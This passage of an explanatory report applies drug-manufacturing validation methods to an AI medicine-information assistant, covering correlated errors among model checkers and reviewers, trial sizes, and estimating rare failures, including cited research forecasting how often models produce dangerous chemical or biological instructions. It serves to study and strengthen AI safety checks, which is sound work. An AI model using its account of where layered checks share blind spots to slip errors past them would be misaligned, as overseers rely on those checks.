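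Buying the second model from another supplier doesn't make it an independent check. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between strong models from different suppliers (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between strong models and small open ones was only 0.07. Although the small models were wrong about a third of the time, on these figures a strong judge and a small one would both be wrong on about 3.6% of items, compared with 4.8% for two strong judges. But a small model used as a filter would also block many good answers.

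Giving a checker different information is more promising. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) asked a panel of three small models to spot false claims, made by changing a number or a name in true ones. When the models had only the claim, all three accepted the same false claim more often than they would have if their errors were independent: 3 times as often for altered numbers and 18 times as often for altered names. When the models also had a reliable reference text, they never all accepted the same false claim. This was a best case, since the reference was always the right one. With references found by a simple search engine, the panel still accepted fewer false claims than it did with no reference, but it also rejected more true ones.

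Checks that work by different methods can miss fewer errors together than they would if their misses were independent. Ghafouri's combination of a rule-based program and a vote of language models missed 3% of the planted errors, compared with the 3.8% expected from independent misses, because each method caught errors that the other tended to miss. For the assistant, this favours a short program that compares the dose with the leaflet over a second language model that reads the answer. Bechmann and Albrechtsen likewise treat a second language model as only a supplement, since the two models may have the same weaknesses.

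### Human review has a miss rate too

Many operators would have a person make the last check. Draft Annex 22 allows a manufacturer to test a model less if a person makes the final decision. Under clause 3.3 in PIC/S's text, the description of the model's intended use must in that case include the person's responsibility, and the manufacturer must monitor the person's training and consistency "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 adds that the manufacturer should keep records of the reviews, and that a critical process or a lightly tested model may require a check of every output. In Pharmaceutical Online, Bhandari calls overseeing the reviewer the harder part, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

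Review failed in Drapeau's own case, where quality staff approved the AI tool's mistaken risk ratings one by one. One company's experience is not enough to tell how common the problem is. Drapeau thinks automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, makes such failures more likely. A reviewer sees a finished text with no reliable trace of how the model produced it, and a wrong answer can sound as confident as a right one. He recommends testing whether reviewers under realistic time pressure can detect particular faults, such as an invented reference or an altered fact.

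The health service could do this by mixing 200 planted errors into the answers its pharmacists review. If they catch 160, their miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%, and the log reduction is 0.7. The planted errors should be ones that the filter has passed, because those are the ones the pharmacists need to catch. They should also be rare, because a pharmacist who seldom sees a bad answer may be less alert than in a test where every tenth answer is wrong. If one answer in 1,000 is bad, a pharmacist who reads 300 a day will see a bad one about every three days.

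The reviewer's errors can also depend on the model's. A pharmacist may check an answer less carefully because it is fluent and marked "passed by filter". Bechmann and Albrechtsen suggest that monitoring include giving some of the same tasks to the system and to a person, and comparing the results. If the pharmacist answers before seeing the assistant's version, its mistakes cannot influence the pharmacist's answer.

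Reviewing a sample does little to protect the public directly. If pharmacists read a random 5% of answers before they go out, they can stop at most 5% of the errors. Reading all 10,000 daily answers at a minute each would take 167 hours, the work of about 21 full-time pharmacists. A common compromise is to send a person only the cases where automated checks disagree, but as Zhou and Lin point out, this misses any error that all the checks accept.

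### When a developer may add up the layers

Adding saves a great deal of testing. A developer can show with 95% confidence that a check misses fewer than 5% of errors by planting 59 errors and having the check catch them all. Testing two checks this way takes 118 planted errors, and testing three takes 177. If the developer can assume that the checks miss errors independently, these results support a combined miss rate of about 0.25% for two checks and 0.0125% for three. Confidence in these combined rates is above 99%, because checks that were jointly worse would be very unlikely to pass all their tests. Testing the whole chain directly for the same miss rates, even at 95% confidence, would take about 1,200 planted errors for two checks and 24,000 for three. For three checks, the independence assumption replaces more than 99% of the testing, and the developer needs separate evidence to support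 it.

The best evidence comes from testing each later check on the errors that earlier checks missed. Virologists sometimes do something similar by adding a large amount of virus early in the process and measuring what remains after each step. If the assistant's filter misses 5% of dose errors, the health service needs to plant about 1,180 errors for 59 to get past it. Testing the whole chain would take only slightly more, so with two checks the health service may as well do that instead of adding up separate results for each check.

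With more checks, or very low target rates, direct testing becomes too expensive, and the developer has to rely partly on an argument about mechanisms. The developer should explain why an error that gets past one check would be no harder for the next one to catch, and look for anything the checks have in common. In the assistant, the dose-checking program, the second model and the pharmacist may all rely on the leaflet that the search tool fetched. If 1% of dose errors come from the wrong leaflet, and every check uses that leaflet, the combined miss rate cannot fall below 1% however many checks the health service adds. The total log reduction therefore cannot exceed 2, even if the checks' individual scores add up to 5.

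A developer can justifiably add log reductions for several types of error if it has tested each check on those types, found no important shared dependency, and confirmed that later checks still work on a reasonable number of the errors that earlier ones missed. ICH's cut-off is a sensible extra precaution. A check that catches half of what the others missed is worth having, but its log reduction is only 0.3, and the developer should leave it out of the total. The evidence also stops being valid when something changes. ICH expects manufacturers to reconsider viral clearance after any significant change in the process, including one that raises the amount of virus coming in. Similarly, a new model might make subtler errors that the unchanged checks catch less often.

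### Are some decisions beyond any safeguards?

EMA asked its workshop experts whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. It also asked whether the effort involved might in some cases become so great that manufacturers should not use generative AI at all.

Published answers differ. In its comments on the draft annex, ISPE asked regulators to allow generative models in critical uses after rigorous evaluation and a risk-based justification. Drapeau argues that the last layer must always be a qualified person, because technical controls cannot be accountable for the decision. Klimas accepts that irreversible release decisions may have to stay off limits.

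Whether a decision can be reversed is a better dividing line than whether someone has labelled it critical, because it determines which layers count. If a person can undo a decision before it causes harm, monitoring can catch errors in time. Otherwise, only the checks that come before the decision offer protection. Suppose a model errs in 1% of irreversible decisions and the tolerable rate is one in 10 million. The checks would need a log reduction of 5, meaning they miss at most one error in 100,000, and a direct test would take about 300,000 planted errors without a miss. Adding the log reductions measured separately for each check could give 5 on paper, but if one error in 1,000 evaded every check for the same reason, the true figure would be at most 3. Until a developer can rule out such shared weaknesses, it cannot prove that its safeguards are adequate for irreversible decisions, even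 if adequate safeguards are possible in principle.

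## Process performance qualification and statistical confidence

Once a drug maker has settled its operating conditions and controls, it has to show that they work together. It does this in a trial called process performance qualification, which normally consists of several commercial-scale batches. The equivalent for the medicine-information assistant would be a planned test of the whole system, with the search tool, instructions and filter in place, before the public can use it.

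### What happens in the trial

The trial has to resemble ordinary production. Under the FDA's 2011 guidance, the company runs it in the real factory on equipment it has already qualified, using its routine procedures and the staff who will normally perform each step. Good tablets made by the engineers who designed the process would be weaker evidence, because those engineers won't be running routine production. The European Commission's validation guideline, *Annex 15* (2015), is a little looser. It allows development staff to make the batches, though the Commission expects production staff to take part.

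Before the trial starts, the company writes a protocol that sets out the operating conditions, tests, acceptance criteria, number of samples and statistical methods. The relevant departments, including the quality unit, must approve it. The company takes more samples than it would in routine production, enough to give statistical confidence about differences within and between batches. Where appropriate, this heavier sampling continues after launch until the company has enough data to estimate how much the process varies.

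The FDA expects the company to document a science-based justification for any data it leaves out. Under Annex 15, a result that misses the acceptance criteria is a deviation, and the company must investigate it fully. The company must also justify scientifically any later change to the criteria. It then writes a report that states clearly whether the process met the conditions in the protocol and, if it did not, what has to happen before the company can conclude that it does.

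These rules apply to AI with little change. Routine conditions would mean the hosting set-up that the public will use, under a normal load, with no engineer adjusting the instructions. The rule on leaving out data matters most when a trial allows few failures. If the protocol allows none and one answer states an excessive dose, a tester could turn a failed trial into a pass by deciding that the question was ambiguous and deleting it.

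It is sometimes right to delete tasks from a test. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. They published this reason and compared the results with those for the full set, which is roughly what the FDA asks of a drug company.

In special cases, such as a shortage of a medically necessary drug, the FDA lets a company sell trial batches before the trial is complete. It expects this to be rare, and the company has to watch complaints about those batches closely. A developer that releases a "beta" version and learns about its faults from users treats this exception as normal practice. Unlike a drug maker, the health service can run its trial on real cases without putting anyone at risk, because the assistant can answer questions from the pharmacists' telephone line while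 callers hear only the pharmacist.

### Three good batches

For decades, companies commonly treated three successful batches in a row as proof that a process was valid. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Regulations* rejects this as too simplistic. It states that no American rule sets a minimum number of batches, and acknowledges that the agency's earlier guidance helped spread the idea. In Europe, Annex 15 still considers it generally acceptable that three consecutive batches "could constitute a validation of the process", but each manufacturer must justify its number and may need to add data from later batches.

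That wording will probably not change soon. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept paper on the revision of the guidelines on Good Manufacturing Practice* (2026) opened a revision of Annex 15, but according to GMP Publishing the first draft is due only in December 2026 and the final text in April 2028. The revision's main aims are to make the annex mandatory for makers of active substances and align it with ICH's guideline on risk management.

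Three passing batches alone are weak evidence that a process is reliable. If a share q of all batches would pass, the chance that three independent batches all pass is q³. Setting q³ = 0.05 gives q ≈ 0.37, so three passes show with 95% confidence only that at least about 37% of batches would pass. A process that spoils one batch in five would pass this trial 51% of the time. To show with the same confidence that at least 95% of batches would pass, the company would need 59 passes in a row.

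But a drug company doesn't rely on three passes alone. It has experiments from the design stage, and it measures how far each batch is from the limits. Statisticians express this distance as the process capability index,

Cpk = (distance from the average to the nearest limit) / (3 × standard deviation).

Suppose a tablet's strength must lie between 475 and 525 mg, and batches average 500 mg with a standard deviation of 5 mg. The Cpk is the distance from the average to the nearer limit divided by three standard deviations, which here is 25/15, or 1.67. If the results follow a normal distribution, a Cpk of 1 means that at most 0.27% of batches fall outside the limits. Bryder, Etling and colleagues calculate in *Stage 2 Process Validation*, a discussion paper from the engineers' society ISPE, that a measured Cpk of 1.6 or more over 11 batches gives 95% confidence that the true Cpk is at least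 1. If the 11 batches were recorded only as passes, without measurements, we could be 95% confident only that at least 76% of batches would pass.

The paper offers three ways to choose the number of batches, depending on how much risk remains after development.

| Remaining risk | Based on experience | Based on Cpk | Based on expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Moderate | 5 | 11 | 6 |
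| High | 10 | 14 | 9 |

The Cpk figures can include suitable batches from development. Expected coverage is the average chance that the next batch will fall within the range of results already seen. For n batches it is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is only 50% after three batches. If the remaining risk is severe, the process is not ready for a trial, and according to the paper, extra batches cannot make up for poor development. Bryder and colleagues admit that the choice of confidence level is partly arbitrary. BioPharm International's *Stage 2 Process Validation* (2017) reviewed these methods and found that the industry had no standard way to choose.

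The assistant's operator cannot use most of this reasoning, because a dose check gives only a pass or a fail, and calculating a Cpk requires knowing how far results are from the limit. But the operator can produce 3,000 answers in a third of a day, so it can estimate the failure rate directly by counting failures.

### How many runs without a failure

The calculation for AI runs is the one for batches, with the failure rate in place of the pass rate. If each run fails with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this chance to be no more than 5% when p is at the limit, so that a system at or above the limit would rarely pass. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

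n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this is 2.9957/0.0010005, or 2,995 runs after rounding up. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3, so n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works in reverse: after n runs without a failure, the upper confidence bound is about 3/n. (For a limit of one in a million, it gives 3 million runs, which is more than most testers can afford to mark.)

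A trial that allows no failures will reject many systems that are good enough. If the assistant's true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 runs without a failure. The tester can allow one failure and run more questions. The number of runs must then satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

where the two terms are the chances of no failures and of exactly one. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the answer is about 4,740.

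| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | About 6,290 | 39% | 97% |

All three plans protect the public equally, since a system with a failure rate right at the limit passes only 5% of the time. The larger plans are less likely to fail a good system, but a developer that wants to pass reliably still needs a true failure rate well below the limit, perhaps a tenth of it.

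The tester has to choose the plan in advance. If the health service plans for 2,995 runs but extends the trial to 4,740 after seeing one failure, a system at the limit gets a second chance to pass, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the markers notice every failure. If they catch only 90%, a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 appears as 0.9 in 1,000, and the plan that allows no failures needs 3,328 runs. Marking will probably cost more than computing. At a minute per answer, one pharmacist would need about 55 hours to mark them all.

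### Ten runs of the same question

The formula applies only to independent runs, and runs on the same prompt are usually not independent. Drug makers face the same problem with tablets. If the powder for a batch was too wet, every tablet in that batch may dissolve slowly. Testing 100 tablets from each of three batches therefore gives much weaker evidence about next month's production than testing one tablet from each of 300 batches. This is why the FDA wants confidence about variation between batches as well as within them.

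For the assistant, a prompt plays the part of the batch. If a question is confusing, all ten runs on it may go wrong together. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the results on one prompt go together. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results on different prompts, and 1 if all the runs on a prompt succeed or fail together. Correlation multiplies the variance of an average of m runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, so K prompts with m runs each are worth about

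K × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Kohli used the same formula to count independent judges on a panel of models.

Suppose the health service runs 300 prompts ten times each and sees no failures. If runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 545 independent ones (3,000/5.5). The rule of three then gives an upper confidence bound of 0.55% on the failure rate, more than five times the 0.1% the service would get by treating all the runs as independent.

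| Prompts | Runs on each | Total runs | Worth, at a correlation of 0.5 | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 300 | 100 | 30,000 | 594 | 0.50% |
| 1,650 | 10 | 16,500 | 3,000 | 0.10% |

Repeating the same 300 prompts a hundred times barely helps, because however often the health service repeats them, they never give more information than 300/0.5, or 600, independent runs. A tester who wants to support a claim of a low failure rate should use as many different prompts as possible and run each one once.

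The figure of 545 is approximate and conservative. If all the failures came from a few prompts that each fail half the time, the correlation would also be about 0.5, but an exact calculation for the same clean trial would give a bound of 0.50%. A more serious problem is that a trial with no failures provides no information about the correlation, because every result is the same. The health service would need an estimate from earlier tests in which some runs failed. Without one, it can assume a correlation of 1 and count each prompt once, which here gives a bound of 1%.

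Choosing questions in groups causes the same problem. Suppose a pharmacist picks 50 medicines from several hundred and writes 60 questions about each. If the assistant has the wrong leaflet for one medicine, many of its 60 answers may be wrong. With a correlation of only 0.05 between results for the same medicine, the 3,000 questions give about as much information as 760 independent questions. Drawing questions at random from everything users ask, with no more than one from each user, avoids this.

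Repeated runs still help distinguish random failures from those that recur on the same prompts. It makes sense to do them on a smaller set of prompts and report the results separately from the failure rate.

### Right on average, right once, right every time

Repeated runs allow three measures of success. Average success is the share of all runs that succeed, pass@k is success in at least one of k tries, and pass^k is success in all k tries. Two systems with the same average can differ widely on the other two measures, as these invented ones do.

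| System | Average | At least one of four tries | All four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on every question | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| Always right on 90% of questions, never on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If runs on a task are independent, the chance of succeeding k times in a row is the single-run success rate raised to the power of k. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents under simulated production stress, cautions that real runs often don't follow this rule. Testers should measure success in all k tries directly instead of calculating it from the single-run rate.

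The right measure depends on the use. Success in at least one try matters when somebody can recognise the good answer, as a programmer can by running the code. That measure is nearly useless for the assistant, because a person who asks about a dose usually can't tell which of four answers is right. The claimed failure rate describes average success, which determines how many people get a bad answer each day. Success in every try matters when many people ask the same question. If the assistant is right 99.9% of the time on a popular question, there is a 37% chance that the next 1,000 people who ask it will all get a good answer.

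*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap between occasional and consistent success can be in strong models. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries and succeeded at least once in every family, but they averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

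Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that gets a random 3% of its answers wrong will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The results still show that a high score on single tries can hide unreliability even on easy tasks, but they aren't a guide to everyday failure rates. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which the assistant doesn't need.

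Agents take many steps, so they have more chances to go wrong. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the temperature set to zero wherever a model allowed it, and found that agents able to solve a task often failed on some runs. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Over the two years of releases in the study, calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy) and compliance with rules improved noticeably, while consistency improved little.

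In other tests, agents also repeat the same failures. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of its analytical tasks, which it labels "go", "divert" or "stop". On the "divert" tasks, 11 agents never got all three attempts right, and the best agent did so on only 11% of tasks. GPT-6-astra solved each "stop" task on either all three attempts or none, so the within-prompt correlation was as high as it can be. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on "stop" tasks and steadier on "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. A correlation measured on one model or one type of task may therefore be badly wrong for another.

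### How far reporting has moved

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic urged developers to treat a model's test score as an estimate from a sample. He recommended reporting a standard error with every score, enlarging it when questions come in related groups, and comparing two models question by question. He found that accounting for these groups more than tripled the standard error on some popular tests, which is equivalent to losing about eight-ninths of the questions.

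Reliability researchers now go further. Kelly and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves always, sometimes or never, and uses paired statistical tests to check whether a change in the set-up moved tasks between groups. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) extends the idea from repeated runs to different wordings of the same question. For more than twenty models, it reports which questions a model answers correctly under every wording, and which under at least one.

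Ordinary reporting has changed less. Rabanser and colleagues write that agent benchmarks still typically report accuracy from a single run, and Kelly and colleagues know of few leading benchmarks that measure consistency across runs. Careful studies can also be small. Running 26 τ-bench tasks five times each gives 130 runs, but with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, they provide only as much information as about 43 independent runs. A score of 90% would then have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

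These error bars also fail when a test finds no failures, which is when safety claims need them most. The usual standard error of a failure rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), is then zero, as if the test had proved the system perfect. The zero-failure formula avoids this problem. But even a good confidence interval only describes performance, and qualifying a system also requires a limit set in advance. The interval also doesn't describe the failures themselves. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes that test reports list recurring failures, their severity, and whether and how quickly the agent recovered.

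### A protocol for the assistant

A protocol for the assistant could read as follows. The trial will test whether version 3.2, on its public hosting set-up, states a dose above the leaflet's maximum in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to adults who ask in English about doses of non-prescription medicines. The health service will draw 5,300 such questions at random from recent calls to its telephone line, at most one per caller, and put each to the assistant once, in the caller's own words, over two weeks that include busy and quiet hours. Users will not see the answers. Two pharmacists, who between them have caught all of 29 planted dose errors, will separately check every answer against the leaflet, and a third will settle disagreements. The assistant passes if it makes no more than one error, which gives 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, even if the pharmacists miss one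 error in ten. The service may exclude a question only if it falls outside the stated population, and the person who decides must not have seen the answer. The service will also run 200 of the questions nine more times each and report how often the assistant was right every time, but these extra runs will not affect whether it passes. Any change to the model, instructions, search tool, filter or hosting will end the trial. The chief pharmacist and a safety officer who did not help to build the assistant will approve this protocol before the first run and sign a report afterwards that lists every error and exclusion and states whether the assistant passed. If it fails, the service will find and correct the cause before it starts a new trial with new questions.

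## Sterility assurance and failures too rare to observe

An assistant that passed that trial could still give almost one excessive dose in every 1,000 answers. Nobody would accept a similar rate of contamination in injections, because a contaminated injection bypasses the skin and gut and can cause a fatal infection. When a medicine can withstand heat, its maker therefore aims for a sterility assurance level of 10⁻⁶, meaning a chance of at most one in a million that a unit still contains a living microorganism after sterilisation. Makers support this claim without testing millions of units.

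### What the finished-product test misses

The standard sterility test for a large batch of injections uses 20 units. The laboratory puts their contents in a growth medium, waits 14 days and checks whether anything has grown. If 1% of the batch is contaminated, the chance that all 20 units are clean is 0.99²⁰, so the test misses the contamination about 82% of the time. If one unit in 1,000 is contaminated, the test misses it 98% of the time.

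By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one unit in a million is contaminated would require testing about three million units and finding no contamination. Most batches are smaller than that, and the test destroys every unit tested. Technicians also occasionally contaminate a sample by accident, and in a test of millions these false positives would far outnumber the units that were already contaminated.

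### How heat supports a claim of one in a million

Makers study the sterilisation process instead. For steam, the usual test organism is *Geobacillus stearothermophilus*, a harmless bacterium whose spores are unusually hard to kill with moist heat. A laboratory heats the spores to 121°C for different lengths of time and counts the survivors. Each fixed period of heating kills roughly the same proportion of the spores that remain. If D is the time that kills 90% of them, the number left after t minutes is

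N(t) = N₀ × 10^(−t/D),

where N₀ is the number at the start. Suppose D is 1.5 minutes and a vial starts with 100 spores. After 3 minutes, one spore is left on average. After 6 minutes the average is 0.01, so about one vial in 100 still contains a spore. After 12 minutes there have been eight tenfold reductions, and 100 × 10⁻⁸ is 10⁻⁶, or one vial in a million.

This requires less extrapolation than it seems to. A laboratory can put a million spores on a paper strip. Eight tenfold reductions leave an average of 0.01 surviving spores per strip, so about 3 strips in 300 will still grow bacteria. The laboratory can observe the whole reduction because each spore is a separate trial, and 300 strips carry 300 million spores.

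Extrapolating from the strips to the vials assumes that a vial contains no more than 100 microbes, that none is hardier than the test spores, that the steam heats even the coldest vial enough, and that spores die independently. The maker can check most of this by counting microbes before sterilisation and putting thermometers and spore strips in the coldest places. Survival curves sometimes flatten near the end, for example because some spores clump together, so many makers leave a wide margin. They plan for a million resistant spores and twelve tenfold reductions, although the real product contains far fewer microbes, and weaker ones.

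### When the medicine cannot be heated

Heat would ruin many vaccines and protein medicines, so their makers use aseptic filling instead. They pass the liquid through a very fine filter, sterilise the vials and stoppers separately, and bring everything together in an extremely clean room. Contamination comes from events such as a glove tearing or someone clearing a jam by hand, and no known law relates the contamination rate to the amount of care taken.

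The maker therefore tests the process with a media fill, in which staff run the normal line but fill the vials with growth medium instead of medicine, then incubate them for at least 14 days. FDA's *Sterile Drug Products Produced by Aseptic Processing* (2004) recommends at least three successful runs in a row for a new line and a run every six months after that. Everyone authorised to enter the room should take part at least once a year. The runs should include problems that occur in production, such as stoppages and tired operators, and the maker should not clean the room specially beforehand. A typical run fills 5,000 to 10,000 units.

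| Units filled | FDA's response to one contaminated unit | FDA's response to two |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | Investigate, then revalidate the line | Investigate, then revalidate |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | Investigate and consider a repeat run | Investigate, then revalidate |
| Over 10,000 | Investigate | Investigate, then revalidate |

The allowance does not grow with the size of the run, because the FDA treats any contamination as a sign of a possible problem with the line. Annex 1, the European guideline on sterile medicines, is now stricter. Hogan Lovells' *Can sterile drug manufacturers implement EU GMP Annex 1 requirements before August* explains that the 2008 version was aligned with the FDA's guidance and that the 2022 version tightened the criteria. Under the 2022 version, a single contaminated unit fails a run of any size.

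A run of 10,000 units with no contamination shows only that the contamination rate is below about 1 in 3,300, with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million units with no contamination, or 150 years at two such runs a year. A media fill can therefore expose a bad line, but it cannot prove a rate that low. Confidence in aseptic products depends mainly on the filters, the barriers between people and vials, and constant monitoring of the air and staff. The FDA holds the maker fully liable for any non-sterile unit it ships, regardless of how many contaminated units were allowed in the media fill.

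Like a media fill, the medicine-information assistant's trial simulates real use and can reveal a bad system, but the number of runs limits how low a failure rate it can demonstrate.

### Software's attempt at a kill law

To justify claiming a failure rate far lower than testing can show, an AI developer would need a treatment that cuts the rate by the same proportion each time it is applied, and a reason to expect this to continue once failures are too rare to count. Finding and fixing faults one by one is an obvious candidate. Software engineers describe this process with statistical models called reliability growth models. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether such models could support claims of the low failure rates that aircraft control needs, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

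In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of the failure rates implies that each fix cuts the rate about fourfold. But the second and third fixes cut it 9-fold and 41-fold, while the last three cut it less than twofold each. Spores of one strain are about equally easy to kill, whereas software faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures, and testers tend to find the most frequent causes first.

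Even if the line held, it would not help much. For a failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours, in a system that handles ten inputs a second, engineers would have to remove 23 faults. Finding the last one would take 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure. Plain testing would be no better, since the average wait for a single failure would be over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

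Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. The assistant is closer to this exception than to a flight computer, because each answer is a separate case and the health service can run thousands at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that somebody has to determine whether each output is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it. Ashmore (2014) also argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

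### What prior evidence can add

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a tester should believe after a period without failures. If the tester starts out with no useful knowledge of the system, the chance that it will get through another period of the same length is only about 50%. For separate runs, and a tester who at first considers every failure rate equally likely, the chance that the next m runs will all succeed after n clean ones is

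(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 3,000 clean answers, the assistant has an even chance of giving 3,000 more, but only a 0.3% chance of giving a million.

Evidence from before the test can improve on this, but a claim of a very low failure rate has to rest mostly on that earlier evidence. Suppose the health service thinks the assistant's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and then sees 2,995 runs without a failure.

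| True failure rate | Chance of 2,995 clean runs | Probability after seeing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 41% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 56% |

The test almost rules out the worst rate but barely distinguishes between the other two. Anyone who is confident of a one-in-a-million rate after the test must have been fairly confident of it beforehand.

Decades of measurements on the same kind of spore justify such confidence for steam, and a mathematical proof or a test of every possible input can justify it for a short program. Neither kind of evidence exists for a language model. Its developer may know how earlier versions failed, but no one has established how a training method relates to the rate of failures too rare to have shown up.

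### Forecasting from the worst questions

One statistical pattern does allow limited extrapolation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that some questions are much more likely than others to produce a bad answer. It defines a question's elicitation probability as the chance that one run on that question produces a bad answer. Even if a test of 1,000 questions finds no bad answers, testers can use the highest of these probabilities to estimate how fast the risk grows as the system receives more questions.

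They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest. They then fit a straight line relating those scores to the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reason to expect such a line for many distributions. If it holds, every tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. In the invented example below, the exponent shrinks by a third each time.

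| Number of questions | Chance of an excessive dose on the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on questions designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation when checking their forecasts, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the token probabilities without generating answers. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 questions and forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions.

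The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts about 90,000 questions based on 900. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller experiment with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one question would produce harmful instructions in more than half of its runs.

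The method assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, and that ten points are enough to show the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, and their forecasts extended no more than a thousandfold beyond the test set. For example, questions about a medicine that went on sale last week may cause a kind of error that none of the ten worst test questions resembles. Unlike the kill law, which shows how heating a vial for longer makes it safer, their line shows how risk grows with use, not how to reduce it.

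### Making rare outputs common enough to count

The forecast requires elicitation probabilities, and measuring a very small one by running the model repeatedly could take millions of runs. Importance sampling can reduce that number. Suppose the assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an excessive dose on a certain question. A tester alters the model so that it gives an excessive dose one time in ten, then runs the altered model 1,000 times and gets about 100 excessive doses. The alteration made each of these 100,000 times more likely, so each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. The total is 0.001 failures in 1,000 runs, or one in a million. In practice the alteration raises the probability of some wrong answers more than others, so each one gets its own weight.

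*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, applied this idea to inputs rather than outputs. It used tiny models with one to four layers that always chose the top-scoring token, and tested methods for estimating how often random input would make a particular token score highest. The true rates, known from 4.3 billion runs, lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each method was limited to 65,536 runs.

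Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that favoured the token, gave the best results. A second method used the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. It split each set of activations into two parts, treated the parts as independent, and recombined them, turning 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling, and it does not require finding an input that triggers the failure. The Center is interested in such methods because finding that input can be hopeless even when the probability of failure is easy to work out.

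*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) takes this further by calculating a network's output distribution from its structure, without sampling. The method's advantage over sampling grew as the event became rarer. The kill law is convincing because it rests on an argument from the mechanism. The paper's argument is also from the mechanism, but it covers only simple networks with random weights, not trained language models.

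Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the Center's tiny models again and found that the methods fail in different ways. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one token to another. For a safety claim, overestimating is usually the better mistake, since an estimate of zero could lead a developer to release a dangerous system.

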